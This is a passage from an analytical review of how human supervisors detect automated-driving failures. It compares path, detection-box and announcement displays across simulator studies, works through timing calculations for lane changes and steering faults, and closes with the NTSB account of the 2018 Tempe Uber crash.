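| Path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

These figures are on the model's internal scale and are not percentages. The effect through awareness was significant for all three displays, and none of the direct effects was. Wang and colleagues read this as evidence that the displays work through awareness. But for the path display, the direct effect and the effect through awareness cancel out, so the model's best estimate is that drivers with this display were no more successful than drivers without any display.

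The direct effects are also too uncertain to dismiss. The 95% confidence interval for the boxes' direct effect runs from −0.68 to 0.70, so the experiment could have missed a direct effect larger than the effect through awareness. The researchers calculated that it had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. Their mediation model also used a single estimate of the link between awareness and success for all displays, although in their regression this link differed from one display to another.

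The displays rank differently in a second model, which estimates remaining time. Adding the two parts of each display's effect gives a gain of 0.30 for the boxes, 0.28 for the path and 0.45 for both together, apparently in seconds. The combined display, which the researchers criticise for lowering awareness, therefore has the largest estimated gain. This ranking is far from certain, because only the boxes' effect through awareness was significant.

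A more basic problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew how it had ended. Someone who has just braked for a pedestrian knows that they noticed the pedestrian, so success may have raised the ratings as well as resulting from awareness. The researchers could assign displays at random but not awareness, and an alert driver would probably both rate their awareness highly and take over in time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. They also cite research by Nasser and colleagues on the mismatch between how aware people feel in automated cars and how well they recognise hazards.

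Recordings of brain activity are a partial check on the ratings. Drivers who reported higher awareness had weaker alpha waves over the parietal region, towards the back of the head, a pattern neuroscientists associate with visual attention. However, the statistical model that included this relationship explained only about 5% of the variation. Models in which the display changed awareness, and awareness then changed brain or muscle activity, fitted the data poorly.

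The paper is also inconsistent about driving at night. Its results put awareness 0.25 points lower at night than by day, but its discussion reports higher awareness at night and calls this a "night-time vigilance effect". The figures support the lower value. Drivers tensed their arm or leg muscles in preparation more often at night, which may reflect greater caution, but they were less successful at taking over. A smaller error is that the discussion lists perceived safety among the things the display changed, although the analysis found no significant effect. The test statistic for boxes against no display is also probably a copying error, because it is identical to the one for night against day and has the wrong sign.

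### Keeping the path in view

A Toyota simulator experiment found a much larger benefit from displaying the planned path. The researchers analysed data from 44 of the 48 company employees who took part. The car drove itself along an urban expressway for about 20 minutes while the participants kept their hands off the wheel and watched the traffic. They had to take over if necessary.

A head-up display showed a small icon of the car between two lane markings. For one group, three markers above the icon constantly showed the car's sideways position one, two and three seconds ahead. The other group saw an arrow only when the car was about to change its path. Both groups also saw a yellow triangle when the car had recognised an obstacle, 8.2 seconds before the car would reach it. Near the end of the drive, the car failed to detect an object in its lane and kept going straight towards it.

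| | Constant markers | Arrow at changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who avoided the object | 19 of 21 | 13 of 23 |
| Time to collision when hands reached the wheel | 4.02 s | 2.20 s |
| Time to collision when the driver took over steering | 3.11 s | 2.02 s |

All three differences were significant. Both groups could have noticed that the triangle was missing. The drivers with the arrow display also had to notice that no arrow had appeared, while those with the markers could see a path continuing straight ahead. This suggests that a wrong path on the display is easier to notice than a missing message, which is a problem for any car that shows only its changes of course.

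The US Department of Transportation's *Driving Simulation Study Showed Trajectory Pointers in Automated Driving Systems Improved Driver Interventions* (2024) misreports these results as a reduction in collisions of 56% to 90%. Those numbers are roughly the shares of drivers in the two groups who avoided the object. Among drivers shown the arrow, 43% hit it, compared with 10% of those shown the markers, a reduction of 78%. Every driver had a display, so the experiment cannot show how much either design improves on having none.

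The drivers' hands reached the wheel about 4.2 seconds after the triangle should have appeared with the markers and about 6 seconds after with the arrow, so they responded 30% sooner with the markers. The US Department of Transportation reports an 82.7% faster reaction time, but it calculated that figure from the time left before the collision, which was 4.02 seconds with the markers and 2.20 seconds with the arrow.

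With the markers, drivers put their hands on the wheel 1.8 seconds earlier but started steering only 1.1 seconds earlier. On average, they held the wheel for about 0.9 seconds before taking over, compared with 0.2 seconds for drivers without the markers. These intervals are rough because the averages cover slightly different sets of drivers. Drivers who saw the problem early may have used some of the extra time to find out whether the car would still react.

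Part of the display's benefit may also come from prompting drivers to take hold of the wheel, which would help less if they were already holding it. In another silent failure, *Do Hands-On or Hands-Off Drivers Perform Better* (Hussain, Large and Harvey, 2025) found that drivers first steered after 3.7 seconds on average if their hands were on the wheel and after 8.5 seconds if they were not. All the hands-on drivers acted before the car crossed the lane boundary.

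In *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023) had participants supervise a simulated car with or without its planned route drawn on the windscreen, a comparison missing from the Toyota experiment. *Walking the Line*, an earlier presentation of the project, proposes that a driver who can see the car's route may notice a coming collision in time, even without a takeover request. According to Wang and colleagues, the projected path improved takeover responses in silent failures, which agrees with the Toyota result.

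*Augmented Reality Head-Up Display* (2022), an experiment at the Technical University of Munich, also found a benefit. Its 52 participants supervised a Level 2 car in a simulated city, where the car's speed control and steering each malfunctioned once. Drivers with the augmented-reality display took over sooner and crashed less often than drivers with a baseline display. They also spent less of their time looking at the instrument panel, which may partly explain the difference. Among drivers who avoided a crash, the quality of the takeover was no better with augmented reality.

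Crashes remained frequent with both displays in the Munich experiment, and the researchers concluded that partly automated city driving needs a further safeguard. Because the experiment compared complete display designs, it does not show how much the path or the boxes contributed separately. Still, it casts doubt on whether the Toyota result would carry over unchanged to city streets, where a driver has far more to watch than one object on an expressway.

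### Judging a path in a photograph

In 2023, the Australian researchers who used the coloured path published an online experiment with 394 licensed drivers. Each participant looked at six photographs of traffic, taken from the driver's point of view, and decided whether a human needed to intervene. Every photograph showed a planned path that was either safe or about to cause a collision, and some also had blue boxes around road users, signs and traffic lights.

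They answered correctly 87% of the time. Adding boxes made no significant difference to their accuracy, their speed or how useful they found the display. Wang and colleagues found that boxes raise awareness, but in their driving simulator a missing box was a clue to the failure. In the photographs, the same road users had boxes whether the path was safe or dangerous, so the boxes gave no clue to the right answer.

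The 87% also needs care because the researchers had told participants to answer "yes" whenever the path forecast an unsafe manoeuvre, and had shown them examples of safe and unsafe manoeuvres. The experiment therefore tested whether people could interpret the path when asked to look at it. Every photograph included a path, so the results don't show how well participants would have judged the scenes without one. The percentage is also based on 3,151 answers, although 394 people judging six photographs each would give only 2,364.

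Participants made more mistakes when the path was dangerous than when it was safe, and for a supervisor, mistakes about dangerous paths are worse. They responded faster to dangerous paths, but still took 4.8 seconds on average. That would use up almost all the warning from a display that shows the path for the next five seconds, although the 4.8 seconds includes the time to move a cursor and click.

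Trust in the photographed car fell when the planned path was dangerous, as a supervisor's trust should. On a scale of 1 to 7, it averaged 5.46 when the path was safe and 2.24 when it was dangerous. Wang and colleagues' result is less reassuring, because their path display raised trust across a series of failures. However, their drivers gave one rating after each event, so their trust may have dropped at the critical moment and recovered by the time they answered.

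### Why boxes and paths do well in different experiments

Participants in the experiments had different tasks. Someone looking at a photograph knows there is a decision to make, and a clear path provides most of the information needed to make it. A supervising driver first has to notice that a decision is needed. Boxes may help with this by encouraging the driver to keep checking the surroundings, even if they add little once the driver is examining a particular conflict.

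A simulator experiment with 25 drivers suggests that graphics that help drivers choose an action are more useful than graphics that only mark an object. An automated car came up behind a slow vehicle and vibrated the seat to signal that the driver should take over. In some drives, a coloured sphere highlighted the slow vehicle. In others, a carpet of colour on the road showed whether the next lane was free, or an arrow indicated whether to brake or change lanes. None of these graphics significantly changed the driver's first reaction to the request. Drivers made more correct decisions with the carpet and the arrow, but the researchers did not report the same improvement for the sphere.

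Those drivers were playing a game on a tablet, and the vibration alerted them when they were needed. The carpet also showed where the driver could go, not where the car planned to go. The results therefore apply to how drivers choose an action after an alert, not to whether they notice a failure that triggers no alert.

Another possible explanation is clutter. Wang and colleagues suggest that drivers shown both the boxes and the path had lower awareness ratings because they had too much to process. The experiment did not measure mental workload separately, so this remains a guess. The questionnaire score also depends on how complex people found the situation and how much attention they had to spare, so a crowded display could lower it even if the driver saw just as much of the road.

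Evidence of overload from the other experiments is weak. Drivers in Munich reported no more workload with augmented reality than without it. In the Australian photographs, adding boxes to the path did not make the display seem harder to use (the average ratings were 4.66 with boxes and 4.61 without). But people who can study a still photograph for as long as they like are unlikely to be overloaded. A busy street with dozens of boxes that move and change as the car drives would be a much harder test.

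Drawing boxes around only the road users near the car's planned path reduces clutter, but the driver then cannot tell whether a pedestrian without a box was left out as unimportant or missed by the software. Selective announcements create the same problem. Displaying the planned path avoids it because the path takes up little space and the driver does not have to interpret anything missing from it.

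A real car would also have trouble drawing the path in the right place. A one-degree error in its direction moves the line almost 90 centimetres at a distance of 50 metres, enough to make a safe path appear to run through someone standing at the kerb. Wang and colleagues avoided such errors by adding the graphics to recorded drives, frame by frame. In a real car, the line may also shift while the driver is judging it, because the software keeps revising its plan. Drivers who had seen several false conflicts might wait longer before acting on a real one.

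How often failures occur also affects how much a display can help. Drivers in Wang and colleagues' study had practised a silent failure and then met six more, so even those without a display had good reason to watch the road closely, which left less room for a display to improve takeovers. The Toyota drivers knew that the system had limits but met only one failure, after the car had correctly overtaken other vehicles and avoided an obstacle. Their experience was closer to ordinary supervision, where the car is nearly always right, but one event on one expressway is limited evidence for a general conclusion.

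The largest disagreement may be about what counts as success. *The effect of AR HUD on enhancing the driver's trust* put eight drivers in a simulated Level 2 car on a collision course with a motorcycle at a junction. It compared a baseline display, a risk alert and an augmented-reality picture of the risk to see which made drivers most confident about letting the car continue without a takeover. By that standard, a good display prevents intervention. This is sensible if the car has recognised the motorcycle and will brake, but otherwise the same confidence could cause a crash.

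Another recent design, from *Task-Based AR-HUD in Autonomous Driving*, presents the car's planned movements as proposals that the driver has to approve. It is meant to keep drivers of Level 3 cars involved during long periods of watching. The paper compares it in a simulator with linear and dynamic displays. Asking for approval could expose a bad plan before the car acts on it if the driver checks the road each time, but a driver who has approved hundreds of good plans may approve the next one out of habit.

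## Which information reveals which failure in time

No published experiment appears to have compared how supervisors who received behaviour announcements and supervisors who received control signals handled the same failure. The comparison therefore rests on separate studies, which used different failures and began timing at different moments. Johns and colleagues came closest when they compared a steering wheel that turned early with an ordinary one, but nobody in their experiment received announcements of the car's manoeuvres.

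A direct comparison would also be easy to get wrong, because if drivers with announcements did better, the cause could be the message's content, its earlier arrival or the use of speech. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, argues that experiments on how cars prepare drivers should vary content, timing and modality separately. Here, that would mean giving both groups their cue equally early and testing them on a planning error as well as a steering fault.

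Even without such an experiment, we can work out which displays could show a given error, because a display of one stage's output cannot reveal a mistake made at a later stage.

| Failure | Announcement | Planned path | Detection display | Control signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The software misses an object | Names a dangerous manoeuvre, or is absent | Leads into the object | Lacks a box | Wrong once the manoeuvre starts, or absent |
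| It recognises everything but chooses the wrong manoeuvre | Names the wrong manoeuvre | Shows the wrong manoeuvre | Looks correct | Wrong once the manoeuvre starts |
| The steering or brakes do not follow the plan | Looks correct | Looks correct | Looks correct | Wrong at once, depending on what it measures |
| The car leaves the conditions it was built for, unnoticed | Often looks normal | May jump about | May lose objects or lane lines | May become unsteady |

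The last row is the least certain, because the symptoms depend on which condition has changed. The table also leaves out timing, and a cue that reveals a failure may still come too late.

### A lane change into an unseen motorcyclist

As an illustration, suppose that a car is about to change lanes and its software has not recognised a motorcyclist riding alongside, 1.5 metres away. The car announces the lane change three seconds before it starts to steer. It then accelerates sideways at a constant 1 m/s², so it covers the gap in

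√(2 × 1.5 / 1) = 1.73 seconds

A supervisor who hears the announcement has 4.73 seconds before the car hits the motorcyclist. If they need 2.5 seconds to notice, decide and act, they have 2.2 seconds to spare. They act half a second before the car begins to steer, so they only have to cancel the lane change. A supervisor with the same reaction time who relies on the steering signal has only 1.73 seconds. They would have to swerve back, but would act 0.8 seconds after the collision.

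The same calculation works for the other cues, such as a line showing the car's planned path. Suppose a supervisor notices a change in the path once the far end of the line has moved half a metre sideways, which corresponds to one second of steering. The supervisor then notices the change four seconds before the car steers if the line covers the next five seconds, and two seconds before if it covers three.

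| Cue | Notice before steering starts | Time to spare if the supervisor needs 2.5 s | Time to spare if the supervisor needs 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path covering 5 s | 4 s | 3.2 s | 0.7 s |
| Announcement | 3 s | 2.2 s | 0.3 s late |
| Path covering 3 s | 2 s | 1.2 s | 1.3 s late |
| Steering signal shown 1 s early | 1 s | 0.2 s | 2.3 s late |
| Ordinary steering signal | None | 0.8 s late | 3.3 s late |

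The last column matters because supervisors may need more than 2.5 seconds. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (2021), a study of how people could supervise merging automated cars, allows five to eight seconds because people in at least one setting needed that long to take control safely. A supervisor who needs eight seconds would be too late with every cue in the table. To give that supervisor enough time, the car would have to announce the lane change at least 6.3 seconds before steering.

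Two simplifications also make the results too optimistic. Saying "moving left" takes 0.6 seconds at the rate Hsu and colleagues use, 0.3 seconds a word. The car also keeps drifting sideways for a moment after the supervisor steers back. If they steer back at 3 m/s², they have to begin within 1.5 seconds of the start of the lane change, not 1.73. With both corrections, the announcement leaves 1.4 seconds to spare. The steering signal shown one second early leaves no time to spare, and drivers given an extra second in Johns and colleagues' experiment acted only about half a second earlier.

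The announcement also helps only if the supervisor knows about the motorcyclist or looks in the mirror, and that glance has to fit within the 2.5 seconds. The planned path has the same weakness here, because a motorcyclist alongside is outside the forward view and the line on the windscreen bends into a lane that looks empty. If the motorcyclist were some way ahead, the line would run into them, and the supervisor could see the conflict without turning their head.

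The experiment in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* resembles the case with only a steering signal, because drivers had no cue from the car until the automation's torque on the steering wheel began to rise sharply. The researchers started timing at that point. They report the difference between the two steering modes in standardised units, not seconds, so the results do not show how many drivers would have met a limit of 1.73 seconds. Every automated trial also contained a failure, which probably made the drivers more alert than ordinary owners would be.

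If the software had recognised the motorcyclist but wrongly judged that there was room, the times would be the same. However, the correct box around the motorcyclist could reassure a supervisor who assumes the car will keep clear of anything it recognises.

### The same swerve with a steering fault

Now suppose the software plans to keep the car in its lane, but a fault turns the front wheels and the car accelerates towards the motorcyclist at the same 1 m/s². Only the control signal reveals the error, because the announcement is still "keeping lane" and the planned path still follows the lane. If the software redrew the path from the car's current position, the line would lead back to the middle of the lane, which would also look sensible.

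It reveals the error too late, however. The supervisor again has 1.73 seconds and needs 2.5.

Whether the control signal reveals a fault also depends on what it measures. A gauge that displays the software's steering command will show the error if the command is wrong, but it will look normal if the command is right and the steering motor turns too far. A steering wheel mechanically linked to the front wheels will turn in either case. A display meant to expose steering faults therefore has to show both the software's command and what the wheels are doing.

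A weaker fault leaves more time. At 0.25 m/s² the car takes 3.5 seconds to cover the gap, which gives the supervisor a second to spare. At about 0.48 m/s² the supervisor has just enough time. But a weaker fault is harder to notice because the steering wheel moves less. At 72 km/h, in a car with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres and a steering ratio of 15 to 1, a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s² takes roughly six degrees of steering-wheel movement, while 0.25 m/s² takes only about 1.5 degrees.

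People can easily overlook movements of this size. In Kerschbaum, Lorenz and Bengler's *Highly automated driving with a decoupled steering wheel*, 32 BMW employees took two ten-minute drives in a simulator, one with a steering wheel that turned with the car and one with a wheel that stayed still. Seven noticed the difference unprompted, ten remembered it only when the researchers described it afterwards, and fifteen had not noticed it at all. The wheel never turned by more than about six degrees, and most of those who missed the difference said they had not looked at the wheel. The participants were not supervising the car, so a driver with both hands on the wheel would probably notice more. Those who had noticed the difference generally preferred the moving wheel, and said a drawback of the still one was that it removed a way to detect failures.

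*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* measured how drivers' responses change with the strength of a steering fault. Participants supervised a simulated car on a bend with an 80-metre radius. In each 15-second trial, the researchers added a constant error to the car's rate of turn. The errors ranged across trials from negligible to large enough to need rapid action. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Milder faults gave drivers more time to act, but their responses were also slower and more variable, so they lost some of the extra time.

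The same paper cites laboratory response times of one to two seconds for obvious faults that need urgent correction, so the assumed 2.5 seconds may overestimate how long drivers take to respond to a sharp swerve. With 1.73 seconds available, some drivers would act in time and others would not. The paper's model includes this variation between drivers and predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

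The car can detect a steering fault, unlike a missed motorcyclist, because software can compare the planned path with the car's actual movement without recognising anything else on the road. But if the software sounds an alarm once the car has strayed 20 centimetres, 0.6 seconds have passed and the operator has 1.1 seconds left to respond. That is too short for most people, so the car needs to correct the fault itself.

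Safety engineers already grade faults in a similar way. ISO 26262, the international standard on malfunctions in road vehicles, uses four classes of controllability, from C0 for hazards that drivers can generally control to C3 for hazards that are difficult or impossible to control. Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, note that these classes assume an attentive driver. For vehicles without one, they propose measuring how long the system takes to detect a fault, start a fallback manoeuvre and reach a safe state. The system must complete all three steps within the fault-tolerant time interval, the time between a fault and the harm it could cause. In the steering example that interval is 1.73 seconds, whether a person or a computer makes the correction.

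If the software commands braking but the brakes do not respond, the car's announcement and the command both look correct, so the supervisor has to notice that the car is not slowing. The announcement may help, because a supervisor who has just heard "slowing down, pedestrian ahead" expects the car to slow and has reason to be alarmed when it holds its speed.

If the car makes an emergency stop for no reason, no display is likely to help the operator intervene in time. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), an analysis of the roles people play in automated decisions, uses emergency braking as an example of an action too fast for a person to correct. People can influence it only beforehand, for instance by adjusting the system's sensitivity or how close an obstacle must be to trigger braking.

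### When the car should brake and does nothing

An omission is harder to notice than a wrong action, because the supervisor has to decide whether the car is failing to act or is just late.

In the earlier braking example, a car travels at 20 metres a second towards a stationary obstacle and should start braking 67 metres away to stop comfortably. Suppose it normally announces braking two seconds in advance, when the obstacle is 107 metres away, but this time it has not recognised the obstacle. The supervisor again needs 2.5 seconds to act.

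| What the supervisor relies on | Distance when the failure first shows | Distance left when the supervisor brakes | Required deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing announcement, noticed at once | 107 m | 57 m | 3.5 m/s² |
| Missing announcement, after waiting 1 s | 107 m | 37 m | 5.4 m/s² |
| Five-second path running into the obstacle | 100 m | 50 m | 4 m/s² |
| Missing brake command, noticed at once | 67 m | 17 m | 11.8 m/s² |

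The last driver will almost certainly crash unless they can steer around the obstacle. The missing announcement is the best cue if the supervisor notices it immediately, but this is unrealistic because few people know to the second when an announcement is due. If the supervisor spends even one second in doubt, the planned path is the better cue.

Research on robot supervision suggests that inexperienced supervisors may wait even longer. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), people supervised a robot exploring an area. Novices relied on clear signs, such as the robot stopping or making no progress, and one said afterwards that they could have intervened sooner. Experienced operators gave the robot more time and stepped in when they saw it navigating inefficiently. Waiting does little harm when a robot is standing still, but a car that fails to brake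 may look normal while it travels another 20 metres every second.

Sometimes missing an object causes a car to act rather than fail to act. A car in a queue stays slow because of the vehicle ahead, so it speeds up if it loses track of that vehicle. Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022) tested this in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* with 24 drivers on a simulated ring road. After eight minutes, they fed the controller a false distance of 1,000 metres to the vehicle ahead.

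Each driver experienced this failure under two arrangements. In one, the automation worked both pedals while the driver steered and watched the road. When it failed, it accelerated towards the vehicle ahead. In the other, the driver worked the pedals and the automation guided their foot by changing the accelerator's stiffness. When it failed, the accelerator became easier to press. Five of the 24 drivers crashed when the automation worked the pedals and none crashed with the guiding pedal, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.07). The smallest gap to the vehicle ahead was significantly larger with the guiding pedal.

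In the run that the paper illustrates, the automated car was following 6.5 metres behind another vehicle at about 4 metres a second, on a road with a limit of 7 metres a second. If the vehicle ahead kept its speed, the automated car would take at least 2.2 seconds to close the gap, even if it reached the limit instantly. It is therefore plausible that most drivers could brake in time but a few could not.

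With the guiding pedal, drivers still controlled the speed, because the car could not speed up unless they pressed it. The result therefore does not show that feeling the throttle command makes people better supervisors. The failure also came with the weaker of the pedal's two signals, the softening that prompted drivers to speed up. Koerten and colleagues made the stiffening that prompted drivers to slow down ten times as strong. They had also tried guidance through the brake pedal, but dropped it after drivers in early trials said it made them feel unsafe.

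### Leaving the conditions the car was built for

Some limits are easy for a car to predict. If its map shows that the approved stretch of motorway ends in one kilometre, a car travelling at 130 km/h can give 28 seconds' notice. A takeover request suits this case better than any continuous display.

Other limits go unnoticed, for example when low sun gradually hides the lane markings. The problem then starts in recognition, so a detection display may show it first, as lane lines disappear or boxes flicker. The announcements and steering commands can look normal as long as the software's estimates happen to be right. The supervisor may have many seconds of notice or almost none, depending on when an estimate first goes wrong.

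Johns and colleagues tested a failure of this kind, in which the car lost the lane markings near a motorway exit. A display of the markings that the software had recognised might have warned drivers before the steering wheel moved, but the drivers had no such display. Some still switched off the automation before any cue from the steering wheel, probably because they saw the vehicle they were following head for the exit. The researchers left these drivers out of the reaction-time analysis. Traffic may give the first warning, as it probably did for these drivers, and a display can do harm if it draws the driver's eyes away from the traffic.

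Conditions that cause the automation to fail can also prevent its emergency plans from working. Shinde and colleagues distinguish the fallback a vehicle is designed to achieve from what it can achieve in a particular place. A blocked hard shoulder, sun glare or uncertainty about the car's position may prevent the car from stopping safely. Supervisors might benefit from seeing current conditions next to the system's limits, such as "heavy rain, approved for light rain only". They could then take over before the first error, provided the car can measure the relevant condition.

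### What early notice costs

The earlier a car announces a manoeuvre, the more time there is for traffic conditions to change and force it to cancel. A gap may close, or a slow vehicle ahead may speed up, and each cancelled manoeuvre makes the next announcement a little less believable. Johns and colleagues chose a preview of one second partly because it was short enough for drivers to connect the wheel's movement with the car's. The lane-change calculation supports a lead of three seconds or more, so a preview short enough to interpret easily may come too late.

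Early notice also gives supervisors more chances to intervene needlessly. Suppose one announced lane change in 10,000 is dangerous, and a supervisor stops every dangerous one but also 1% of the safe ones. They will cancel about 100 safe lane changes for each dangerous one they prevent. This may be acceptable for lane changes, since cancelling one before it begins usually delays the vehicle by only a few seconds. The same error rate would be much worse if each needless intervention were a hard stop in front of a lorry. Control signals can also lead to needless interventions. In Spießl's experiment, drivers gripped the moving wheel and switched off the automation by accident.

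Frequent cues can also lose their effect. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025), a study of how drivers respond to an automated car's suggestions, one participant said that continuous beeping had made them indifferent to it. Participants most wanted help when they had little time to decide and when the stakes were high.

Listening takes effort. In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, participants listened for target letters in a stream of speech during some trials, and this affected how quickly and consistently they responded to steering faults. Constant announcements may likewise make a supervisor slower to feel a steering fault that the announcements cannot reveal, though the study does not prove this, because listening for letters is harder than hearing "keeping lane". Feng proposes that a car should ask the driver a question only if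 the answer helps the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes. The same test would rule out many routine announcements. Designers cannot apply it by asking drivers which messages they like, because Feng warns that drivers may rate the information more highly without being any more aware of the situation.

To reduce the talking, the car could announce every lane change and every turn across traffic, and stay silent while following its lane. This selects announcements by manoeuvre instead of by danger, so a car that has failed to detect a motorcyclist would still announce the lane change that puts the rider at risk. A steering wheel that moves with the front wheels would show the car's steering during lane-keeping without adding speech, although a sharp steering fault would still need an automatic correction. Neither cue would help when the car fails to brake when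 it should, so the supervisor also needs to see the planned path.

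## Why informed supervisors miss failures or intervene wrongly

The calculations so far assume that a supervisor who notices a failure in time will act on it. But people have watched an obstacle approach without doing anything, looked away long enough to miss one, and taken over from cars that were driving correctly. Better information can prevent some of these errors, but others come from a wrong belief about what the car will do.

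### Watching the obstacle and still hitting it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested what drivers do after half an hour with automation that makes no mistakes. On a Swedish test track, participants supervised a Volvo that followed another vehicle at up to 70 km/h, while a safety driver in the back seat imitated the automation. The researchers had told participants to supervise throughout and intervene when necessary, and had mentioned that the car might not handle objects in the lane. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead suddenly left the lane, revealing a garbage bag or a stationary inflatable car about 60 metres away. The Volvo did not brake or warn the driver.

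Of the 76 drivers who faced this test, 21 (28%) hit the object, even though all but one of the 76 kept their eyes on the road throughout the last two seconds. The object had also been visible for a few seconds from the top of a hill, 11 seconds before the car reached it.

*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) later timed each step of the same drivers' responses from video. After the event, each driver had rated how much they trusted the automation to handle the object. Forty-six gave high ratings, 26 gave low ones and four were in between.

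| Median time before reaching the object | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| First sign of surprise | 7.3 s | 7.6 s |
| Hands on the wheel, if not already there | 2.4 s | 1.2 s |
| Start of steering | 1.9 s | 1.1 s |
| Drivers who crashed | 0 of 26 | 21 of 46 |

Drivers with high trust noticed something unusual at about the same time as the other group but took longer to act. At 70 km/h, a driver who brakes 1.9 seconds before reaching the object can stop in time by decelerating at 5.1 m/s², while one who brakes 1.1 seconds before it needs 8.8 m/s², which is close to the limit of an ordinary car. Most drivers steered instead of braking. None of the 21 who crashed braked, and about half of them never began to steer.

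Pipkorn and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the automation to act. They propose that drivers who expect the car to respond let an obstacle loom larger before stepping in. This fits the accumulation models of braking, since the drivers had plenty of evidence of an obstacle but too little that the car would ignore it.

The link between trust and crashing may be weaker than the table suggests, because drivers rated their trust afterwards. Someone who has just hit a garbage bag may conclude that they must have trusted the car. More than half of the high-trust drivers avoided the object. Those who crashed tended to show surprise later than the other high-trust drivers, and 70% of them had paid little attention to the road ahead during the preceding half-hour. Inattention may therefore have contributed to the crashes, along with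 trust.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator experiment, found a similar gap between seeing a hazard and acting on it. Automation did not consistently delay drivers' first look at a hazard, but they made their first manoeuvre later than in manual driving, with less time left before a collision.

The track experiments did not test a display of the car's plan. Showing the planned path as a line straight through the garbage bag would have corrected the drivers' mistake, because they would have seen that the car was not going to avoid the bag. With a general warning about objects in the lane, they had to work that out themselves in three seconds.

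### What a hands-on rule changes

Victor and colleagues required 30 of the 76 drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and reminded them if they let go. Nine of these 30 crashed, compared with 12 of the 46 without the rule. The rule also didn't make drivers steer sooner. In the experiment that compared equal groups, drivers with the rule began to steer a median of 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, compared with 1.6 seconds for drivers without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

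This seems to contradict Hussain and colleagues' simulator result, in which drivers with their hands on the wheel responded to a silent failure in less than half the time. The type of failure probably explains the difference. A driver holding the wheel can feel the car drift out of its lane, but feels nothing unusual when it fails to avoid something straight ahead. Pipkorn and colleagues likewise cite an experiment in which requiring drivers who ignored attention reminders to hold the wheel led to more successful interventions when the car drifted sideways.

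A hands-on rule can also cause accidental takeovers. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, users of Tesla's driver assistance described switching it off by mistake while applying torque to the wheel to prove they were holding it.

### Directing attention outside the car

Some designers try to direct the driver's gaze to the part of the road that matters. *Supporting the changing driver's task* (Van den Beukel, van der Voort and Eger, 2016) compared three interfaces in a simulated traffic jam, in which the car drove itself at up to 50 km/h. The 37 participants could read news or choose music on a tablet when they thought it safe.

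The simplest interface used only sounds, and another added an icon behind the steering wheel. The most elaborate one added coloured lights along the edges of the windscreen and side windows, in the direction of the hazard. Yellow meant the driver should pay attention, and red meant the driver should take over immediately. The seat vibrated only with the red light.

When two motorways merged and the car gave a purely visual alert, drivers noticed it in 19 of 23 trials with the lights but only 9 of 22 with the icon. At a busy junction, drivers also perceived the surrounding traffic better with the lights than with the icon, although the overall comparison of the three interfaces was not statistically significant.

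Some drivers noticed a hazard but did not foresee what they might have to do. When another car overtook illegally on the right, at least 92% of drivers noticed it with each interface, but only 50% to 58% realised that they might have to take over.

The lights and vibration brought no measurable benefit when drivers had to prevent a collision. Drivers crashed in ten of 49 such trials with this interface, seven of 48 with sounds alone and six of 47 with the icon, differences small enough to be due to chance. Twenty-one participants found something unpleasant about how the light-and-vibration interface drew their attention, and five said it had frightened them. Van den Beukel and colleagues suspect that the combined signals startled some drivers. They also suggest that, without a clear instruction, people may have waited to see whether the car would act, as many drivers on the Swedish track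 did.

A signal that is right for supervision may therefore be wrong for intervention. A light that draws attention towards the hazard suits a driver who has several seconds to look and think, but a driver about to crash needs to be told what to do. Both kinds of signal depend on the car detecting the hazard, so neither would help in a silent failure.

### The Tempe crash

Even a well-designed visual display does little to help someone who is looking at a phone. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

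| Time before impact | What the software did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Had not yet detected the woman | Looked down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 s | Detected her but classified her as a vehicle | Kept looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Changed the classification several times | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 s | Recognised an imminent collision and held back braking | Kept looking down |
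| 1 s | Continued to hold back braking | Looked up |
| 0.2 s | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | Had not yet taken over |
| 0.02 s | Handed over control | Began to steer |

Each time the software reclassified the woman, it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept predicting that she would stand still or continue along the next lane. Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although their safety drivers regularly encountered them.

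The engineers had added the one-second pause in braking so that the car would not react violently to false alarms and the safety driver would have time to take over. The pause began 1.2 seconds before impact. Even if the alert had sounded then, a driver who needed one second to respond would have acted only 0.2 seconds before impact.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start braking in time. While the car was moving on public roads, this driver had spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console, where she had put her phone. Phone records showed it was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

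The driver was distracted even though she had completed Uber's three-week training course, which covered the system's limitations and included practice with dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. She had also completed the route 73 times in automated mode. The NTSB described her prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a machine less carefully than it requires. Repeated uneventful trips can encourage this complacency even in people whose job is to expect failures.

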